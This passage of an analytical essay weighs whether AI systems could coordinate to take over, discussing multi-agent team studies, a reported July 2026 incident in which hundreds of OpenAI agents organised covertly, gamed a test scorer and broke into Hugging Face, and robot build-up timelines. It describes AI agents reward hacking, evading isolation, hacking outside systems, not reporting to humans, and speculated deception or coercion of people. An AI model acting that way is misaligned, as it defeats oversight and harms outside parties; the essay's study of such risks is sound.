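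Models from different companies have less in common, since their weights differ and training may have given them different goals. But they can communicate in ordinary language, and the similarities in training that Amodei describes could give them some of the same faults.

Kokotajlo expects copies of a model to behave as one. In a 2025 interview with Luisa Rodriguez, he imagined up to five companies, each running a million copies of its one to three smartest AIs. He counted these as about ten minds, which would get to decide almost everything. If he is right, Olson's argument gives people much less protection, because ten parties could bargain with one another over a takeover that ten million selfish individuals would find very hard to organise.

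### When teams of agents do worse than one

Current AI systems give some evidence of how well machines work together. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team. It tested 260 combinations of task, model and team structure, and gave each the same tools, prompts and computing budget.

| Task | Team's result compared with a single agent |
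|---|---|
| Financial analysis, with a central coordinator | 80.8% better |
| Web browsing, with agents messaging one another directly | 9.2% better |
| Planning in a game, depending on the kind of team | 39% to 70% worse |

These changes are relative, so if a single agent completed half of the planning tasks, a team that did 70 percent worse would complete 15 percent of them.

Agents can easily divide financial analysis because each can study a different part of a company's accounts, but planning is hard to divide because each step limits the next. A single agent has the full history of its work, while members of a team know only what the others report of theirs in messages. Writing and reading those messages also uses part of the budget.

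Mistakes also spread through teams. When agents worked independently and the system simply combined their results, errors multiplied about 17-fold. A central coordinator that checked the work reduced the increase to about fourfold. Teams also tended to do worse than a single agent on tasks where it succeeded more than 45 percent of the time.

Kim and colleagues got that last result with a fixed computing budget, so each agent in a larger team had less to use. An AGI's developer could give every extra copy its own chips, so the result doesn't necessarily mean that teamwork will matter less as models improve.

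Teams of AI agents often fail because of how people set them up. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of research on AI agents, describes a 2025 study in which Cemri and colleagues examined seven popular systems for running teams of agents on more than 200 tasks. The teams were often hardly better than single agents. About 42 percent of the failures came from system design, such as unclear roles or no rule for when to stop. About 37 percent came from problems between the agents, such as conflicting assumptions or information that one agent didn't pass on. Most of the rest came from poor checking of the finished work. Better prompts weren't enough to fix these problems.

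*The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) proposes to make such systems more reliable by having several agents do the same work and accepting the answer on which they agree. But agents can also agree on a wrong answer. Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, analysed 3,211 failed team discussions on subjects including medicine, finance and coding. Many of the failures began only after the agents had seen one another's answers. The agents settled on an answer too early, ignored dissent, or abandoned a correct answer given by only a minority. Because the collection contains only failures, it can't show how often discussion helps.

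All this suggests that a large coalition of today's agents would be clumsy. But the agents in these experiments were mostly trying to do what people asked, and they failed for lack of skill. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) distinguishes such failures from cases where agents "fail competently", pursuing their own goals effectively and causing harm as a result. People also designed the teams, so the results don't show what agents would do if they could organise themselves.

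### The Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, agents at OpenAI organised themselves. About 1,200 exchanged messages on a board that nobody had authorised, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reconstructed the events over six days at OpenAI. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research.

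OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking skill and meant to keep them isolated from one another. Many could not complete their tasks in the permitted way, so they looked for ways to cheat. Some discovered that they could leave messages on an internal system from which they all fetched software. Shivam's *How OpenAI's AI agents found a way to coordinate* reports that agents had been doing this during training since May. OpenAI had rebuilt the system in early July, erasing the old messages, but the agents found another way to use it.

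The new board began when one agent asked for help with an impossible task. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By July 13, the total had passed 70,000 messages and files.

Most of the work went into fooling the program that would score the test. An agent with an unusually large budget became the main organiser and sent out hundreds of assignments. The recipients often gave part of their work to other agents. They developed rules for claiming jobs, putting work on hold and vetoing plans. After some confusion over who had written what, at least 19 agents adopted digital signatures to prove their identity.

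The agents turned to Hugging Face because they hoped its files would reveal how the scoring worked. On July 10 one of them found working login details for the site on the public internet. The next morning they gained access to private data, and the share of active agents taking part soon rose from about 20 percent to more than 90 percent. The attack began to fade early on July 12, when many agents, including the main coordinators, stopped at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process probably shut them down. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on July 13.

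### How well the agents cooperated

The agents' behaviour fits Sotala's prediction about free-riding quite well. Wijk and colleagues found no sign that agents tried to live off others' work. The agents usually shared what they discovered even when it didn't help with their own tasks, and some volunteered for experiments that were likely to make them fail.

These sacrifices weren't entirely selfless, though. Recruiters looked for agents with little budget left, and many volunteers believed the scorer would reject their work anyway. One agent promised to run an experiment, tried to put it off for two hours and went ahead only after another agent pressured it. The agent that invented one type of risky experiment prepared its own version, then deleted it minutes before finishing because it might have made the agent fail its task. This gives some support to Danaher's doubt about self-interest,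 but the agents' self-interest was too weak to stop the group.

Poor coordination was a bigger problem. One agent gave the others only about 40 seconds to veto a risky plan, heard nothing and went ahead. Another asked everyone to wait, but found that someone had replaced its work. The agents already knew how to produce correct answers, but they shared a belief that the scorer would check how they had obtained them, and hundreds of them spent days on that problem. As Wijk and colleagues understand it, OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so the agents could have got perfect scores without attacking anyone.

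No agent reported the attack to a human. Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 transcripts searched and found only three to six in which an agent considered doing so. Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical, but the report describes only one that refused to join. A few decided that reporting the attack wasn't their job or saw no easy way to report it. Training agents to report one another, and giving them a simple way to do so, might make a future conspiracy harder to organise.

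The agents did sometimes restrain one another. When one suggested emailing a real researcher to ask for access to data, another vetoed the idea as an attempt to manipulate a person, and the first agent dropped it. So an agent's influence over its peers can also prevent harm, at least when the agent objects to a specific action.

### What the attack means for rival models

Nearly all the agents in the attack were copies of two OpenAI models, an internal research model (about 95 percent) and GPT-5.6 Sol (about 5 percent). The attack is good evidence that copies of one model can cooperate on a large scale, and some evidence that a company's different models can. It isn't evidence that OpenAI's models would cooperate with models from Anthropic or Google. OpenAI had also trained its agents to collaborate in some situations, according to one researcher, which may have made them more willing to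 help.

The agents' goals were also unusually compatible. Each was trying to pass a test, the same trick might have worked for all of them, and none lost anything when another succeeded. Agents competing for the same contract would have had more reason to keep secrets and mislead one another.

The attack also did not reveal a lasting common goal. The agents were trying to get good scores and rarely reasoned about how to hide from people, although the search could have missed some cases. But agents that exist for only a few days could still keep a project going for much longer, because their methods could outlast them. The original organiser's predecessor passed on its notes when it was running out of budget, and a later group found the board after July 13 and adopted its digital signatures.

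Carlsmith hopes to keep machines from coordinating, but that looks harder after an incident at OpenAI. The company had tried to isolate its agents, but they found ways to communicate both before and after it rebuilt the system. According to TechCentral.ie's *Hundreds of agents went rogue in lead up to Hugging Face breach*, OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". Isolation could still work if developers built it well, but telling agents to work alone isn't enough.

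The investigation also shows how people depend on machines to check other machines. The transcripts were so long that Wijk and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse most of them, even though copies of that model had joined the attack. The analysing agents made mistakes and often accepted the point of view of the agents they were studying. The investigators didn't notice any lies, but they weren't confident that they would have noticed them. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) reports that Greenblatt had no strong reason to suspect sabotage this time but thinks that will probably change.

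In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra called the attack a major warning shot and possibly the last one we get. According to Mother Jones, she wrote that, compared with the incidents of six months earlier, it felt more than halfway to a full AI takeover. The scale and speed of the cooperation support her concern. How close the attack came to a takeover is harder to judge, because agents trying to raise a test score may not be aiming for power at all.

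### Agreements among people

AI companies also have a free-rider problem, because a company that slows down takes the whole loss itself while everyone shares the added safety. But only a few companies, most of them in two countries, build the most advanced models, so by Olson's reasoning they should find it easier to cooperate than companies in a large industry would.

AI companies have agreed on some things. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the evaluators, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, the news agency ANI reported. This was the easiest of the three steps, because a company can admit evaluators without waiting for its rivals. A coordinated slowdown requires rivals to take part, but Meta's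 chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, implied that the industry didn't need one, according to ETV Bharat.

Later that month, Meta did join a broader agreement, a White House accord with President Trump that Anthropic, Google, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI also signed. The Associated Press described it as a promise by the companies to police themselves, with internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. Those measures could expose dangerous practices, but they wouldn't by themselves make anyone slow down. The accord is voluntary, so a company under pressure from a rival could ignore it without breaking the law.

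The United States and China have so far agreed mainly to talk. On September 25 the US government announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November, according to Axios. The channel could help if agents from one country attacked computers in the other, since each government might otherwise suspect the other of ordering the attack. But the channel doesn't limit what either country can build, and it may be too slow, since the agents at OpenAI went from their first message on the new board to a mass attack in less than three days.

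A limit on AI development would need a way to check that both countries were keeping to it. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez that the main obstacle is mistrust, because each government would worry that the other had a secret data centre where AIs were improving themselves. If inspectors could account for the great majority of chips, any hidden data centre would be too small to pose a large threat.

He thinks it would be relatively easy to learn where the chips are and whether they are switched on. It is harder to tell whether a chip is training a new model or running an existing one, which matters if an agreement bans only training. The hardest part is checking this without exposing state secrets, since neither government will want the other's monitoring devices in its data centres if they might reveal anything else.

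## How long the machines would need humans

An agreement to limit AI chips could work only because people still run the factories that make them. People also operate the power stations, keep the servers cool and replace the parts that break. According to the dependence objection, the first AGIs therefore couldn't destroy humanity and keep running for long.

Cotra accepts this objection when it comes to extinction. In her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, she describes a milestone called a self-sufficient AI population. This is a population of AI systems, together with the chips, robots, factories and power plants that support them, that could keep copying itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. AIs that killed everyone before reaching this point would die out too. But Cotra thinks AIs could plausibly take over the world and keep control of it while still relying on people for important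 physical work. The objection is therefore much less reassuring about loss of control than about extinction.

### From the mine to the server

The supply chain for a single AI chip shows how much work the machines would have to take over.

| Stage | What happens there | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Mine | Machinery digs out high-purity quartz and metal ores | Operate and repair the machinery, often at remote sites |
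| Wafer plant | Furnaces produce silicon, which saws cut into thin discs | Maintain the equipment and deal with faults |
| Chip factory | Lithography machines print circuits on the discs | Adjust each machine and fix it at any hour |
| Data centre | Thousands of chips go into one building | Put up the building, wire it and lay the cables |
| Power supply | Plants and power lines deliver electricity | Build, inspect and repair them |
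| Running server | The chips run the AI | Replace failed chips, pumps and cables |

Every stage also has its own suppliers, such as the companies that make the lithography machines or the trucks for the mine. In a debate with the technology journalist Timothy B. Lee, published as *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Cotra guesses that it takes tens of millions of people to sustain today's AI systems. Nobody has a good count, so she would like someone to map the whole chain and track how the number changes.

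Lee stresses that the work is scattered. Someone has to climb a telephone pole to replace a cable, and if a factory needs a metal from a particular mine in Chile, someone has to be at that mine. A robot may do 99 percent of such a job and still need a person nearby for the rest.

Much of the knowledge isn't written down either. Lee imagines everyone in the semiconductor industry disappearing and leaving the machines and textbooks behind. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because thousands of specialists in Taiwan each know which settings keep a particular machine from failing. Cotra replies that companies would profit from training AI on this kind of work, so AIs may have learned it long before they need it. She adds that AIs may become good enough at learning that they can start an unfamiliar job badly and improve by trial and error. This second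 answer depends on learning from experience, one of the weakest skills of today's systems.

The machines would need some of this work far sooner than the rest. A server without backup power stops almost immediately when the electricity fails, but it can run for years without a new chip. If a tenth of the working chips failed each year and nobody made more, half would still work after six and a half years. AIs that could keep the power on would have that long to learn how to run a chip factory. Cotra notes that they could meanwhile run more copies of themselves on the same hardware by making their software more efficient.

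### Needing people without obeying them

A company needs its workers every day, but they don't usually run it. Karnofsky responds similarly on his blog, Cold Takes, to the objection that machines would depend on humans. He agrees that people's ability to unplug servers would make things harder for hostile machines, but he doesn't find it very comforting.

Karnofsky argues that AIs without bodies could get people to act for them by paying, deceiving or threatening them, or by promising to treat them well later. These helpers could own property and rent servers for the AIs, so that copies could run beyond the reach of anyone who wanted to shut them down. The AIs might also stay on their own company's servers and only appear to be doing the company's work. He compares the situation to a vast population of skilled people on another planet trying to bring down our civilisation over the internet.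 We would worry about them even though they couldn't touch anything here.

He presents all this as speculative examples, but a large workforce of machines would be hard to hide. By Epoch AI's central estimate of what OpenAI's chips could do, a million of them would need about 70,000 chips. If each chip uses 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling, the site would draw about 100 megawatts, as much as a small city. The power company, the chip seller and the neighbours would all know it was there.

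But the authorities would probably take the site for an ordinary data centre because, as Karnofsky points out, it would officially belong to humans. Most of the people involved would not have to keep a secret either. If 1,000 helpers knew the truth and each had a 0.1 percent chance of reporting it in a given year, the secret would have a 37 percent chance of lasting the year. With 10,000 helpers, the chance would be about one in 22,000. So a large conspiracy would almost certainly leak, but a large firm might not if its builders and technicians thought they had normal jobs.

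The machines' activity inside the building would be harder to see than the building itself. Anthropic found its models' break-ins only by searching old records. Factories that produced robots or weapons would attract much more attention than servers, because they need materials, permits and deliveries. Secrecy is therefore most plausible at the start, when the machines mainly need computing power and money, and least plausible when they begin to replace human labour.

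One of Karnofsky's readers thought people would unite once they saw the danger, because a machine takeover would be bad for almost everyone, whereas the sides in a civil war have competing interests. The reader conceded that humanity doesn't have a flawless record of working together on global problems.

In *AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo and several co-authors, people approve the build-up, so the AI doesn't have to hide it. A superintelligent system could attempt a coup in late 2027, but it decides that this is too risky because humans might still be able to shut it down. Instead, it makes itself useful to politicians and generals. In 2028 the United States and China set up special zones where normal regulations don't apply, investors put in trillions of dollars, and people who have lost their jobs come to build factories for very high pay. The AI directs them through their phones and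 augmented-reality glasses. It kills almost everyone in mid-2030, about two and a half years after the last month in which humans had a plausible chance of keeping control.

The story separates control from self-sufficiency, as Cotra does, and shows how a visible build-up might still go ahead. It also helps the machines a great deal by assuming that the system in charge is far more capable than the first AGI would be and that both governments trust it almost completely.

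Lee agrees that an AI could in theory run a whole society through people wearing cameras and earpieces, a decade or more before robots could do all the work. He hopes people wouldn't put up with it. Much depends on how many people the machines would need. Tens of millions of workers could halt the system by staying at home. Cotra is much more worried about the point at which a few thousand or a few hundred would be enough, because a takeover could then rely on a small group of volunteers or people coerced into helping.

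### The robots of 2026

To do without people, the machines would need robots that can do people's work. The Economist's *Manufacturing's 'ChatGPT moment' has arrived* recounts how in 1985 General Motors was setting up a factory in Saginaw, Michigan, that was supposed to run without humans. The robots couldn't tell one car model from another or fit the bumpers, and the company eventually closed the factory. Robots have improved a great deal since, but in 2024 the world had only about 4.7 million industrial robots, or 177 for every 10,000 manufacturing workers. Deloitte predicted there could be 5.5 million in 2026. At that rate, their number would double about every nine years.

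Humanoid robots are much rarer, but companies expect to make them much faster. Fortune (2026) reports that Bank of America forecast shipments of 90,000 in 2026 and 1.2 million in 2030. If shipments grew at a steady rate between those years, they would nearly double every year and total about 2.4 million by the end of 2030. The bank expected the cost of parts for a Chinese-made humanoid to fall from $35,000 in 2025 to less than $17,000 by 2030. Factories have also begun to automate the production of humanoids. Xpert.Digital, a business blog, describes an automated line in Foshan, China, that opened in March 2026 and can make 10,000 a year, a rate at which it would take a century to make a million.

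Shipping a robot doesn't mean that it can do a person's job. Cotra acknowledges that today's humanoids aren't very useful, but she blames their brains more than their bodies. If she is right, an AGI could make existing robots much more valuable by controlling them better. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026), a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, gives some evidence that a good mind can do skilled work even with poor hands. He points out that people have used remote-controlled machines to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, and later used them to build structures under water and perform surgery. Amputees have farmed and welded with a simple split hook that has no sense of touch.

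Lee thinks hands are still a serious problem, because a robot has to apply exactly the right force to pick something up without crushing it. He also worries about repair, because a robot may need a new elbow motor after a week, while a human body can work for decades and heal its own cuts. Binder's examples of remote-controlled machines don't address this concern, since human technicians kept those machines working.

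Breakdowns greatly affect whether a robot is worth buying. Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot working around the clock in place of someone paid $30 an hour would pay for itself in about six weeks. But if it broke down for good after one week, it would have done only about $5,000 worth of work. Cheap repairs would make the investment worthwhile, but at present people have to do them.

Lee thinks it could take 10 to 20 years to get from a humanoid prototype with all the necessary abilities to 100 million or a billion cheap, reliable robots. Six years before the debate, he wrote about a small delivery robot that worked well and seemed about to appear everywhere. The company grew, but its robots are still far from everywhere.

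### Doubling the number of robots

A formula gives the time a build-up would take if it proceeded at a constant rate:

t = d × log₂(R/R₀)

Here R₀ is the number of robots at the start, R is the number needed and d is the time the number takes to double. The logarithm is the number of doublings needed. Growing from 1 million robots to 1 billion takes about ten doublings, which is about ten years if the number doubles every year and two and a half years if it doubles every three months.

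The doubling time matters more than the other two numbers. If the machines needed only 100 million robots, they would save just over three doublings. Tripling the doubling time would add 20 years to a build-up that would otherwise take ten.

*AI 2027* uses Tesla's car plant in Shanghai to estimate how fast the doublings could be. The plant makes about 750,000 cars a year, which together weigh around 1.5 million tons, while it probably weighs well under a million tons itself. The scenario takes this as a hint that a robotic economy might reproduce itself in less than a year. The comparison is too generous, because the plant assembles parts from many suppliers, whose factories and mines would also have to double.

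Binder's method includes the suppliers. He uses US government tables from 2017 that record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. Today people consume about four-fifths of what they produce, partly because new factories would have nobody to staff them. If robots could do the work, most output could go into building more factories and robots, and Binder finds that physical output would then double about once a year without any new technology. The economist Wassily Leontief developed such tables in the 1930s, and in 1945 he used them to project America's steel needs in 1950 to within a couple of percentage points. His success is encouraging, but he was forecasting for an economy much like the one he had measured, and nobody has tested the method on one that doubles every year.

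The table applies the formula to several growth rates. Economic output and the number of robots wouldn't grow in exact proportion, so the times are only rough guides.

| Basis for the growth rate | Doubling time | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial robots, 2024–2026 | About 9 years | About 90 years |
| Binder's automated economy, without fossil fuels | Closer to 2 years than 1 | 15 to 20 years |
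| Binder's automated economy, reinvesting half its output | 20 months | 17 years |
| Binder's automated economy, reinvesting nearly everything | 1 year | 10 years |
| Much better technology than today's | 3 months | 2.5 years |
| A robot economy that grows like grass | 3 weeks | 7 months |

The last row comes from Kokotajlo, who told Rodriguez that grass doubles every few weeks using little more than sun and water, so a robot economy could in principle do the same. He offers this as an upper limit and expects the early stages to be much slower. He thinks the machines would at first pay millions of people to work for them and convert car factories to make robots, much as countries converted factories to make weapons during the Second World War.

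Growth could also speed up as the robots improved. *The Industrial Explosion*, a 2025 essay by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, estimates that the number of robots would double between one and five times before its growth rate doubled, according to a reader's comment on the essay. If the first doubling took a year and the growth rate doubled after every five doublings, ten doublings would take seven and a half years. If the growth rate doubled each time the number of robots did, ten doublings would take about two years.

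Other things would slow the build-up:

- Robots wear out. If the existing robots could build an equal number of new ones each year but half of the old ones wore out, their number would grow by half instead of doubling. A thousandfold increase would then take 17 years.
- Solar panels need energy to make. Another comment on Davidson and Hadshar's essay argues that this limits how fast a solar-powered factory can double. If a panel took a year to produce the energy used in making it, solar power could double no faster than about every eight months, even if all of it went into making more panels.
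- The first steps are slow. Binder expects electricity generation to take about four years to double and another two to double again. Overall production would also need several years to double, because the machine tools required to build robots are in short supply.
- Chip factories are already behind. Cotra says AI companies are straining TSMC, the Taiwanese firm that makes most of the advanced chips, and that it isn't expanding fast enough for the demand she expects in the next year or two.

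Binder doesn't think a few tasks that still need humans would hold growth back much. If people still had to do one task in 20, the workers freed from the other 19 could move to it, and production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers. This is a good reply to doubts about fast economic growth, but it doesn't answer the dependence objection, because a chip factory that needs people for 5 percent of its tasks still stops without them.

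Cotra thinks self-sufficiency could come within five years and is more likely than not by early 2036. Lee gives it less than a 10 percent chance within 20 years, with a median estimate of 50 years and a 10 to 20 percent chance that it never happens. They agree on much of what would change their minds, including how quickly humanoid robots become more numerous, cheaper and easier to repair. Cotra's dates count from 2026, not from the arrival of AGI. If she is right but AGI comes late, after much of the industry has been automated, the gap between AGI and self-sufficiency could be short.

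She also considers a route that wouldn't need a billion robots. A superintelligent system might direct people and robots in laboratory research that led to tiny, partly biological machines that can copy themselves. Lee thinks such a technology might take decades to develop, and Cotra says only that it is hard to show the chance is very low. Without such machines, an AGI that arrived in a world like 2026's would need humans for years.

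### When people are no longer needed

People can bargain with machines while the machines depend on their labour. Similarly, Binder argues that states have listened to their citizens partly because they needed them as taxpayers and soldiers. If machines produced the wealth and did the fighting, a ruler could ignore everyone else, as some rulers who live on oil money already do. Norway is a reassuring exception because it has remained a democracy through decades of large oil earnings, but it was already a democracy before it found the oil.

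This is part of a broader argument known as gradual disempowerment, in which machines replace people in decision-making, art and companionship as well as in paid work. As institutions stop relying on people, the argument goes, they have less reason to serve them, and people have fewer ways to object. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), which criticises such scenarios, credits the concept to Kulveit and colleagues (2025).

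The most common economic objection is that people would still own capital. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a response to the argument, accepts that humans would stop earning wages. But it argues that if AIs don't earn wages either, all income would go to the owners of capital, who are human and could have AIs invest it for them.

Suppose the average household now earns 60 from work and 40 from capital, and that automation makes the economy ten times as large while wages fall to zero. The average household's income rises from 100 to 1,000. A household with an average wage but only a tenth of the average capital sees its income rise from 64 to 100. A household with the same wage but no capital sees its income fall from 60 to zero, unless the government taxes the owners and shares out the money.

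Defenders of the argument doubt that ownership would be so easy to keep. Most of the growth might come from new companies whose shares ordinary people can't buy, so an investor who owned a bit of every listed company could still miss it. Property also depends on courts and governments choosing to protect it. Retired people live on savings and pensions without losing their rights, but their countries still need younger people to work.

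People can also have an income without having control. Near the end of *AI 2027*, people receive a luxurious basic income and keep their titles, but managers only pretend to manage and the AIs have captured the political institutions. A critic could reply that real shareholders and voters would notice and switch to other AIs. This reply is strong if individuals own and direct the machines, but weaker if most of the machines work for companies and states, because an AI can faithfully serve an organisation whose interests no longer match those of the people the organisation was meant to help.

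*Why do we need social singularity?* also notes that these scenarios all assume that AI keeps advancing without interruption while people lose their influence. This is a strong assumption, because voters who were losing their jobs might demand limits long before they became powerless, and customers without wages would buy less of what the machines produced. Binder expects regulation to slow automation but not stop it everywhere, because a country that allowed the robots would soon be far richer than its neighbours.

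Gradual disempowerment is hard to attribute to an early advantage, because it depends on machines being cheap and plentiful, which the first AGIs may not be. AGI might even strengthen humans' position at first, since human physical labor becomes more valuable when machines can do the thinking but there are too few robots to do the lifting. Binder expects investors to compete for construction workers in those years, and thinks more people might work in factories, at least while the boom lasts. Those workers would be in a strong position to bargain over who owns the robots, but only until there were enough robots to replace them.
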